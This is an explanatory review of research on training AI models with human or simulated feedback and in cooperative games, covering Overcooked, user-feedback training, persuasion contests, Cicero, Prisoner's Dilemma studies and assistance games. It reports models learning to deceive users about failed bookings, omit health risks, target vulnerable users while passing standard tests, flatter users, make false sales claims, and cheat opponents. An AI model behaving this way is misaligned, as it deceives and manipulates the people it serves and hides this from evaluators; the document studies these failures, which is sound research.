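In Overcooked, a human partner helps the agent score points, whereas users award the points themselves when developers train a chatbot on their feedback. This is probably the largest form of training alongside people, because chatbot users can rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down as they go. It rewards approval, which a model can win by telling people what they want to hear, so it may not produce concern for users even though the reward comes from their own judgement.

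Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. The model already had safety training and, before this new training, mostly behaved well in their tests. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or down. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then had more conversations.

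In one task, the model tried to book trips for users with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when they heard about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another task, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later gave better ratings if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.

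In those tests, every user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. For conversations resembling therapy, the researchers ran a more realistic test in which most users disapproved if the model encouraged a harmful habit and only a small, vulnerable minority approved. Each user's background information contained clues to their vulnerability, such as being gullible or relying too heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

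Even such a small minority can matter. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 users approve of harmful encouragement and the rest approve of sensible advice. A model that gives everyone sensible advice pleases 980 people, one that gives everyone harmful encouragement pleases 20, and one that tells the groups apart and gives each what it approves of pleases all 1,000. Targeting vulnerable users therefore wins the most approval however few they are, as long as training includes enough of them for the model to learn the difference. An Overcooked agent that does more work for a beginner also adapts to its partner, but its reward makes that adaptation helpful.

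These users also show a gap in the argument for cheap talk. They were free to reject what the chatbot told them, but the vulnerable ones gave it a thumbs up, which trained the chatbot to repeat the behavior.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in examples from standard safety training made little difference, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the model trained on them often helped, but no version of this filtering worked best in every setting. It backfired in the booking task, where the model stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them, for example by asking if they were sure they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

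Standard tests also missed the problem. Models trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model on toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them to please them). Mixing in safety examples improved the harmful models' scores on these tests without making the models much less harmful. A test can easily miss behaviour aimed at a few people if it doesn't include users like them.

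The model in this study had no special training in cooperation and learned to manipulate mainly from feedback, with harmful behaviour appearing within a few rounds. Models that learned harmful behaviour in one situation often showed it in others they had not trained on. The inclination to manipulate people can evidently spread, but here it came from rewards for manipulation and not from learning to cooperate.

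The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and sometimes planned to deceive people supposedly for their own good. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't prove that the model intended to manipulate anyone. But it does mean that a model's stated concern for its users is weak evidence that it cares about them.

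All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them vulnerable. The study therefore shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how often real users give it.

OpenAI later had a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the combined effect of this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

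OpenAI's usual pre-release tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

The episode fits the explanation that the model learned the behaviour from a new reward, but it is not a clean test, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Unlike the behaviour in the simulation, the sycophancy was obvious to many ordinary users, which is probably why OpenAI acted within days. If the model had behaved badly with only 2% of users, the problem might have lasted much longer.

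### Learning to beat rivals

A seller or politician has to be more convincing than a competitor, whereas a chatbot can please one user without disappointing another. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win contests of persuasion makes it less honest. The model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between them, and the model trained on the version most preferred. In a second form of training, it also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought of each version.

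El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on new products, candidates and news stories. They used GPT-4o to look for false claims and other harmful content. The table gives results for models that also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of contests against its untrained version.

| Task | Model | Gain in contests won | Texts with false claims, before and after |
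|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims increased in every row except the last, even though the prompts included instructions to be truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material. The election texts also became more populist; for Qwen, the populist share rose from 26.7% to 29.9%.

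El and Zou's best-known results are a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation. The two numbers in each pair come from different training runs, so the pattern is less neat than it looks. Their most dramatic result, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, does come from a single run, in which the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

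Some of the persuasive gain carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales text to the original in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou did not test whether false claims were the reason.

Comparing the two forms of training gives a rough check on whether modelling an audience makes a model more deceptive. If it does, models that learned to predict the audience's thoughts should have produced more harmful content than models trained only on the winning text. They produced more in six of ten comparisons, less in three and the same amount in one, so any effect was small or inconsistent. The main cause of the harmful content seems to be the reward, which both forms of training share. The study gives no evidence that either model carried over a deceptive habit from earlier cooperation.

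It is also unclear how much rivalry contributed. The rivals in training were two drafts by the same model, and El and Zou had no comparison group that received audience feedback without a contest. Williams and colleagues trained models that learned to manipulate users without any rival.

An older system, Cicero, faced rivals and allies at the same time. Meta built it to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, so anyone can break a promise. In 2022, Meta reported that Cicero had played 40 online games against people and averaged more than double their typical score. Cicero used a planning system to predict the other players' moves and choose its own, and a language model to write messages that fitted those plans. Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to.

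Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2024). In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to attack England through the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone moved into the North Sea, and told Germany that England had been fooled. Park and colleagues regard this as planned deception.

The dispute is partly about what counts as honesty. Cicero's design tied its messages to the moves it was planning at the time, which should reduce outright lies about its next move. But Cicero could still break a promise if its plans changed, and a player can mislead an ally over several turns by choosing what to mention. The exchange with England is harder to excuse as a change of plan.

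Cicero is poor evidence that cooperation leads to deception, because it learned from Diplomacy games in which people both kept and broke their word. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes about two dozen further games in which Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with both deception and persuasion. It could predict its allies and rivals well enough to beat them, but it was not especially good at persuading them. This is some evidence against easy transfer between these two skills, both of which Dafoe and colleagues discuss.

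## Do language models trained to cooperate stay cooperative elsewhere?

Overcooked can't distinguish an egoist from an altruist because its players share a score, but a game that rewards betrayal can, at least when nobody can retaliate. Several research groups have trained language models to cooperate in such games, and in some experiments the cooperation carried over to games the models had not trained on. It is less clear that a stable disposition carried over, because some models' cooperation depends on the names of the actions, how much of the past they can see, or whether the partner can retaliate.

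### What the model reads, writes and earns

When a language model plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, its prompt gives the rules, the points for each combination of moves and usually a record of earlier rounds. The model replies with the name of an action, sometimes after a few lines of reasoning. A program then calculates both players' points and adds the result to the next prompt.

Developers can train a model on such a game in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies. In reinforcement learning, it plays many games and learns from the reward it earns, so the developers have to decide what counts as reward.

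Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the model's reward is its own score, defecting on a cooperator raises that reward from 3 to 5. If the reward is the sum of both scores, which weights them equally like a social value orientation of 45°, defecting lowers it from 6 to 5. The reward can also follow a moral rule that doesn't depend on the points, such as a penalty whenever the model defects on a partner who cooperated in the previous round.

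Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried the first two rewards in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. In one of their games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each sends one message, then both say how many coins they want. Over many rounds, both do best if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take them all, which averages 50 points each per round.

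Open models from several families all became greedy when they were trained with their own score as the reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated to some extent at first but stopped during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin, averaging 27.5 points each. A language model may well start out with cooperative habits from human writing, but ordinary reinforcement learning on its own score can erode them.

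### From one game to another

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking transfer. It used supervised fine-tuning to train the small model Qwen3-14B on the Red-Black Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, the members of a team speak in turn and then vote for Black (cooperate) or Red (defect). Each team gains 3 points if both play Black and loses 3 if both play Red. If only one plays Red, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count for more, including the last, which counts ten times as much.

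A larger model, Kimi-K2, produced the training examples by playing 10,000 games against nine kinds of opponent. The researchers kept examples in which it chose to cooperate and justified this by collective welfare, whatever the opponent had done. They discarded any in which it reasoned about retaliation or only about results.

In scenarios outside the training set, teams of five untrained models cooperated in 24.8% of rounds and teams of five trained ones in 95.6%. The last round makes up a tenth of each game, so the trained teams must have cooperated in more than half of the last rounds, when players had the most to gain from betrayal and nobody could punish it. This goes beyond strategic cooperation, but it may still be imitation, since the model had learned from thousands of speeches in favour of cooperating regardless.

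A single trained model among four untrained teammates raised cooperation to 62.2%. When it could announce its vote but not argue for it, cooperation was 38%, so most of its influence came from persuasion. Five models trained on general reasoning examples cooperated only 31% of the time, so fine-tuning by itself was not the cause.

Hsing and colleagues then moved the trained model, without further training, to Sugarscape. In this simulation, 100 agents on a grid need both sugar and spice to survive, and most have to trade for one of them. Either agent can break a trade after agreeing to it. The researchers gave a trained and an untrained population the same prompt, which cast them as exploiters. The trained agents completed a trade in 91.5% of encounters and 85% of them lived to old age, compared with 21.6% and 13% for the untrained agents.

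The change in behaviour is large, but trading also served the agents' own interests, since those that failed to trade tended to starve. The trained agents also met only one another, so nobody could test whether they would keep agreements with an agent that cheated. Hsing and colleagues point to a shift in the agents' self-described values as a sign of a deeper disposition, but the average moved only from −0.8 to about −0.75 on a scale from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism).

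The trained agents also had less effect on others in Sugarscape, where agents meet in pairs and no agent can address a whole team. Trades between two untrained agents succeeded 34.8% of the time in a population without trained agents, 30.2% when 40% of agents were trained and 38.2% when half were. With half trained, the improvement came mostly late in the simulation.

The same training method can teach a model to cooperate or to defect, depending on which the examples argue for. When Hsing and colleagues trained a model on arguments for defecting and put it among untrained Llama models, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

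### Moral rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) wrote moral principles directly into the reward used to train language models. The models played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a tit-for-tat player or another language model that was learning at the same time. Some rewards depended on the action itself, as in duty-based ethics, and others on its consequences, as in utilitarianism. Training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to several other games with simple payoff tables.

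An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, object that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the model had learned a general principle. A model that has learned to answer one payoff table may answer another the same way without weighing anyone's interests.

An and Du instead trained Qwen3-4B on written dilemmas, rewarding it for choices and reasoning that followed a given moral theory. Its agreement with the theory on unseen dilemmas, scored from 0 to 1, rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for duty-based ethics. This test was also fairly close to the training task, since the new dilemmas came from the same collection and offered two options as before. The model had no partner and gave up nothing by giving the approved answer.

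*Pedagogical Games* reports wider transfer, from purely numerical games to unrelated interactive environments. A model trained with moral rewards on the games, which contained no moral language, then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in those environments. This is the best evidence here that training on games can change behavior beyond them, although 35% was the largest reduction.

The transfer also depended on the training game. It appeared after training on repeated public goods games, in which players contribute to a common pot, but not after two-player games of reciprocity, a family that includes the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One possible reason is that contributing to a common pot helps everyone, including people who gave nothing, whereas a two-player game mostly teaches a model to repay one partner. The game also had to be about as complex as the model could handle.

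### Advantage Alignment

A model that always cooperates is easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues trained models on the players' summed score. In Trust-and-Split, these models averaged 49.9 points when they played one another, almost the maximum. Against greedy models, they got 17.5 while their opponents got 50.6.

Piche and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that some of them had helped to develop for small networks. An advantage is how much better a move turned out than the average. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a move in proportion to the model's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

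weight = own advantage now + β × partner's advantage now × sum of own past advantages

where β sets the strength of the new term and recent rounds count for more in the sum. Suppose β is 1 and a generous move costs the model 1 point and gains its partner 3. If the model's past advantages add up to 2, the weight is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, and training strengthens the move. If they add up to −2, the weight is −1 − 6 = −7, and training discourages it. The model learns to be generous when things have been going well for it and to hold back when they have not.

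The resulting behaviour resembles tit-for-tat. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Pairing | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Own score with own score | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed score with summed score | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed score with own score | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with own score | 26.2 | 30.0 |
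| Advantage Alignment with summed score | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Piche and colleagues also trained new selfish models against fixed opponents. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, the new model learned to cheat. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B conceded. Against a model trained with Advantage Alignment, the new model learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned a higher reward.

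The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy models, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, ended with it producing malformed text. Every partner was another language model or a fixed strategy.

### Is conditional cooperation concern or strategy?

Advantage Alignment is designed to be strategic. Its formula uses the partner's advantage only after multiplying it by the model's own past success, and Piche and colleagues describe the aim as acting in the model's own interest while keeping everyone's payoffs high.

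The last row of the table fits this reading, because the model trained with Advantage Alignment took more than its share from a partner that was trained on the summed score and doesn't retaliate. Taking a coin worth 1 to itself and 10 to its partner makes sense only for an agent with an orientation below about 6°, since tan θ must be less than 1/10. Some of the gap may come from the runs that turned greedy, so the typical model could be kinder than the average suggests.

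However, refusing to cooperate with a cheat doesn't prove indifference, since a person can care about a colleague and still stop doing the colleague's work. A more informative test is whether the model cooperates when its partner has behaved well and can do nothing more for it, as in the last round of a game.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports data from 25 models and 38 games. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt told the models this. In the middle of a game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro behaved in broadly similar ways. Claude cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected, compared with 77.5% and 2.8% for Gemini. In the last round, Claude cooperated in 56.9% of games and Gemini in none, while people usually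 cooperate in 10% to 20%.

Gemini's cooperation therefore looks strategic, while Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake. Claude's figure may understate this, because some of its scripted opponents always defected, and Claude had reason to be retaliating against them by round ten. But Affonso also allows that Claude may not have applied the reasoning that makes the last round different.

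Language models can cooperate effectively for strategic reasons. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models selfish goals and had them play four dilemmas. In single rounds, the models consistently defected. The researchers then added arrangements that can give selfish players a reason to cooperate. Contracts and mediators worked best. Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what each does. A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Repeating the game helped much less when partners kept changing. The models justified most of their choices at least partly by self-interest.

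The researchers had told the models to be selfish, so defection in the single rounds reflects that instruction as much as the models' own dispositions. The experiment does show that a developer can get agents to cooperate without first making them care about others, as long as someone enforces the contract.

Fair offers can also be strategic. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on examples generated by a purely selfish utility function. This model frequently proposed an equal split in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. The offers were consistent with its beliefs about what the other player would do, so a concern for fairness isn't needed to explain them.

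### When the actions are called Circle and Square

A model that cares about its partner's payoff should act the same way whatever the actions are called. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested this with a 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma between copies of the same model. When the actions were called Cooperate and Defect and the models answered without reasoning first, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated every time. Removing the game's name or rescaling the payoffs changed little. When the actions were called Circle and Square, the three models cooperated 52%, 36% and 47% of the time, respectively.

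The researchers also generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. In the six that were social dilemmas, the same three models chose the cooperative action between 0% and 39% of the time. They did not switch to playing well for themselves either. Even the best model came close to an equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, in only 42% of the 48 games.

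Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured which action each layer of a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, favoured. The first three quarters of the layers leaned towards defecting. Then the probability of cooperating rose to 95%, before the last layer lowered it to 39%. This late rise appeared in every version that called the actions Cooperate and Defect, and disappeared when they were called Circle and Square. The researchers could also move the model's choice from certain defection to 92.5% cooperation by fixing a single component of one layer's activity. So at least in this model, the tendency to cooperate seems to be a reaction to the vocabulary and to have little to do with anybody's points.

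Other models do cooperate without the cue. When Affonso labelled the actions with random pairs of letters, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 71.5% of the time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested models from 2024, so their result doesn't show that newer models will stop cooperating under neutral labels, but it is a reason to check. It also weakens any claim of transfer based on games whose prompts use the familiar words.

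### Long games and long memories

Cooperation can also decline within a game. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four dilemmas with copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the models saw more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds and in 20.6% when it could see 80.

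The content of the game history matters more than its length. When researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in a trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in most of the models. A few early defections can apparently remain in the visible history for a long time and keep prompting new ones.

Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on reasoning about the long-term benefits of cooperating, using examples only from a public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 35% to 100% in the trust game, and from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma, where each of two players can gain by undercutting the other's claim. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not the action chosen, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned patience, a habit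 of cooperating, or both. An agent that cooperates only for the long-term benefits still has no reason to cooperate in the last round.

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, tested how a model's earlier training affects this decline. It compared three versions of each of seven small open models: the base model, trained only to predict text; a version fine-tuned on example replies; and a final version trained further on preferences or rewards. Averaged over six games, showing the models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points in the fine-tuned versions and 11 points in the final versions.

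The final versions often looked better in one-off decisions than in real play. The table gives the average difference in cooperation between the final and the fine-tuned versions, in percentage points.

| Game | Single decision | 200 rounds, 40 visible |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Shared resource | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 |

The Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone benefits if one player makes a sacrifice, was the only game in which all seven model families shifted in the same direction. Results in the other games varied widely around their averages. Still, a developer who tested only single decisions could easily conclude that the last stage of training had made a model more cooperative.

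Base models cooperated more than either later version in long games, but this doesn't mean that they were more prosocial. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where players pay to benefit others, base models cooperated about 54% of the time however the payoffs changed, which suggests that they barely took the incentives into account. Later training may have made the models better at recognizing incentives, and so more likely to defect.

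Strategic calculation doesn't fully explain the models' choices either. Averaged over the three versions, they contributed in 73.7% of public goods decisions when the prompt called the round the last one and in 73.2% when it gave a 99% chance of another. Yet in a separate test, seeing a record of past play lowered contributions by 12 to 16 points even in a final round, when reacting to the past could not earn them anything. This looks more like a reaction to how the other players had behaved than like planning or steady concern for the group.

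### Does reasoning make models selfish?

*Habits of Virtue* found that earlier rules had little effect on the generosity of people who stopped to think, which suggests that a reasoning model might also override a cooperative habit. Some results are consistent with this. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game with 20 tokens per round and an option to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B, which does not reason at length, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4 on average. In 69% of its choices it gave a quarter of its tokens or less, which counted as free-riding.

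In the memory experiments, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in one game when it answered directly and 6.9% of the time when it had to reason first. Llama-3-70B also went from always cooperating to almost always defecting in the named Prisoner's Dilemma when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked it to think step by step.

But more reasoning doesn't always mean less cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting and 12.6 at its high one. Affonso tested two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of which reasoned before answering, and they cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 28.5% without reasoning and 26.5% with it. Reasoning can help a model find a profitable betrayal, but whether the model then betrays seems to depend on the rest of its training.

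### Similar skill, different willingness

Affonso's main result is that 25 models differed much more in their disposition to cooperate than in their strategic competence. In games where players have to match each other's choices or think several steps ahead, coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 and scores for strategic depth from 0.54 to 0.90. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, a 48-fold difference. People typically cooperate about 37% of the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once.

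Models with similar skill at coordinating differ in how much they cooperate. The skill therefore doesn't produce a willingness to cooperate, and a developer can't infer one from the other.

The ratio of 48 is large partly because the lowest rate is close to zero. The models also had different partners, since the strongest played only scripted opponents, once per combination, while the smaller ones also played each other. But this difference can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had just cooperated.

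A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Affonso suspects this is because companies use different methods to train models to behave well, but he observed only finished models and could not isolate a cause. Perrault and Wilder also found differences between developers' models.

A developer's earlier models are also an unreliable guide to how its next one will behave. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Companies have released newer models since Affonso's tests, and because cooperation changed so much between generations, someone would have to run the tests on those models to know how they behave.

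### No people at the table

None of these experiments is reported to have had a human partner. The human figures come from earlier studies in which people played one another, and the "partner's interests" were points that another program collected. The evidence is therefore about how models treat other models, and they might treat people better or worse. Agents that learn to do each other favours could do so at people's expense.

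Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, came closest to putting human interests at stake, though the people affected were fictional. In one version of their Prisoner's Dilemma, the model plays the head of a technology company that can win customers from a rival by training on data that violates users' privacy. The users are bystanders whose loss isn't counted in the model's payoff. Other versions involve misreporting earnings to a business partner and selling an environmentally harmful cleaning product.

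None of the nine models chose the ethical option consistently, with rates ranging from 7.9% to 76.3%. All of them cooperated more than they did in a neutral version of the same games. GPT-4o went from 20.1% to 68.1%, while DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 0.7% to 15.3%. The models may have given some weight to the people in the story. They may also have been responding to wording again, because a prompt about violating privacy signals the approved answer much as the word Cooperate does. A researcher could test which explanation is right by describing the harm to users in plain figures, without words of approval or blame, and seeing whether the models still gave up profit to avoid it.

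## Does training an agent on its partner's goals produce concern for people?

Most of the agents discussed so far earned points for soup, cards or coins, and their partners' wishes mattered only when they affected the points. The obvious remedy is to reward an agent for what its partner wants, and researchers have done this by tying the reward to the person's goal, to the other players' payoffs, or to the person's control over what happens next. These agents can be noticeably more helpful, and some give up reward of their own. But the developer decides whose interests count, and an agent can still harm anyone the reward leaves out.

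### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an agent act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goal. The person knows the goal and the agent does not. Both try to maximise

average over goals of the total of R(s, h, a, goal)

where s is the situation, h is the person's action, a is the agent's action and R is the reward at each step. The agent has to work out the goal from what the person does. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to work by Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016.

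Suppose a pot needs one more ingredient, and the person wants either onion soup or tomato soup. The right ingredient earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 10. The agent puts the chance of onion at 60%. It can add an onion now. It can wait until the person reaches for an ingredient, which costs 2 points in lost time, or it can ask, which costs 1 point for the interruption. If waiting and asking both reveal the goal for certain, the expected values are:

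Add an onion: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Wait: 10 − 2 = 8

Ask: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent should ask, or wait if it can't ask. If it were 98% sure of onion, adding one would be worth 9.6 and a question would waste the person's time. The break-even point is 95%. If the person could swap a wrong ingredient for the right one and lose 2 points, adding an onion straight away with a 40% chance of being wrong would be worth 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 9.2, slightly more than asking. An agent that earned the same for either soup would never have a reason to ask.

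Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turned this comparison into a procedure for language models. The model lists a few guesses about what the user means, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and simulates the user's answers to a possible question. It asks only if the expected improvement in its final action outweighs the downside of asking. In a simulated household, the procedure satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning did not substitute for the procedure, since on a separate set of ambiguous questions GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification when its reasoning effort was set above low. All the users in these tests were simulated.

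An agent of this kind asks questions because a mistake would reduce its reward, so its questions are no better evidence that it cares than the plate on the counter was.

### When the agent misreads the person

Uncertainty about the goal doesn't guarantee that the person can correct the agent. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds a third and the robot adds the fourth. A low shape needs both added blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

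Suppose the person wants the low shape, but the robot starts out 80% sure of the tall one. The person puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that people build as if they were alone, so someone who wanted the low shape would always do this and someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. Its belief in the low shape rises to

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it completes that shape by putting the last block on top. If the person had started with a block on top, the robot would have completed the tall shape by putting the last block at the side. Whenever the robot initially assigns the tall shape a probability above two-thirds, it will complete that shape wherever the person puts their block.

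Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses a block partly to send a message. Someone who wanted the tall shape would then put a block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the low shape and builds that. But this also depends on the person behaving as expected. Someone who wants the tall shape and gives no thought to the robot will put the first block at the side half the time, and the robot will then misread it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this worry, but reply that such a robot at least responds to what the person does, and so leaves the person with more control.

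### AssistanceZero

Real people have far more than two kinds of goals. Laidlaw and colleagues created a task in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, where the person sees a house's blueprint but the assistant doesn't. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible blueprints. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake. The assistant can't ask questions, but it can watch and wait, or start with work that requires little knowledge of the plan, such as digging out the foundations once the person has outlined them.

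A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks made it slightly more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might prevent the person from building so it could do the work itself.

Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. From the game so far, a neural network estimates four things: which actions are promising, how much reward will follow, which block belongs at each location, and what the person will do next. During training, the program uses these estimates to search through simulated sequences of moves before it acts. At each simulated step, it draws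 a human action from its predictions and averages the reward over the blocks that the blueprint might contain. The network is then trained to favour the moves that the search chose.

The assistant also needs a realistic model of a human builder to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Those that only maximised reward built faster than people, predicted people's actions badly and produced the worst assistants. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded games by five people. This model placed or removed an average of 245 blocks when it built alone and 179 when it built with AssistanceZero. The assistant completed 26% of the house.

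Sixteen people then built the same house five times each, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with a supervised model and with an expert human player. The supervised model had first learned to predict what builders do next and then to imitate a human assistant. On a five-point scale, participants rated the supervised model's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by AssistanceZero's ability to learn from corrections, because when someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke other wrong ones.

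### Does the assistant care about the builder?

An assistant that undoes its mistakes after a single hint is tracking what this particular person is trying to achieve, which Overcooked agents usually had no reason to learn. This seems considerate, but an assistance game is still a common-payoff game, so removing the wrong blocks is the best policy whether the assistant wants the person to get their house or treats the person as a source of clues about which blocks score.

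The assistant also never has to give anything up, because its only payoff is the shared one. If it has adopted the person's goal, it is already close to an altruist, at least towards that person. An assistant that has learned only to complete likely blueprints might behave differently when someone decides halfway through building a house that they would rather have a garden. But even if it carried on with the house, the reason might be that it can't recognise a garden, since it has trained only on houses.

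The reward, like the soup score, leaves out some of what people may want, such as building the roof themselves. Laidlaw and colleagues could reward the assistant for matching the person's goal only because they had assigned that goal. Developers can't look up what a real user wants, so this kind of training depends on simulated people whose goals the developers have chosen.

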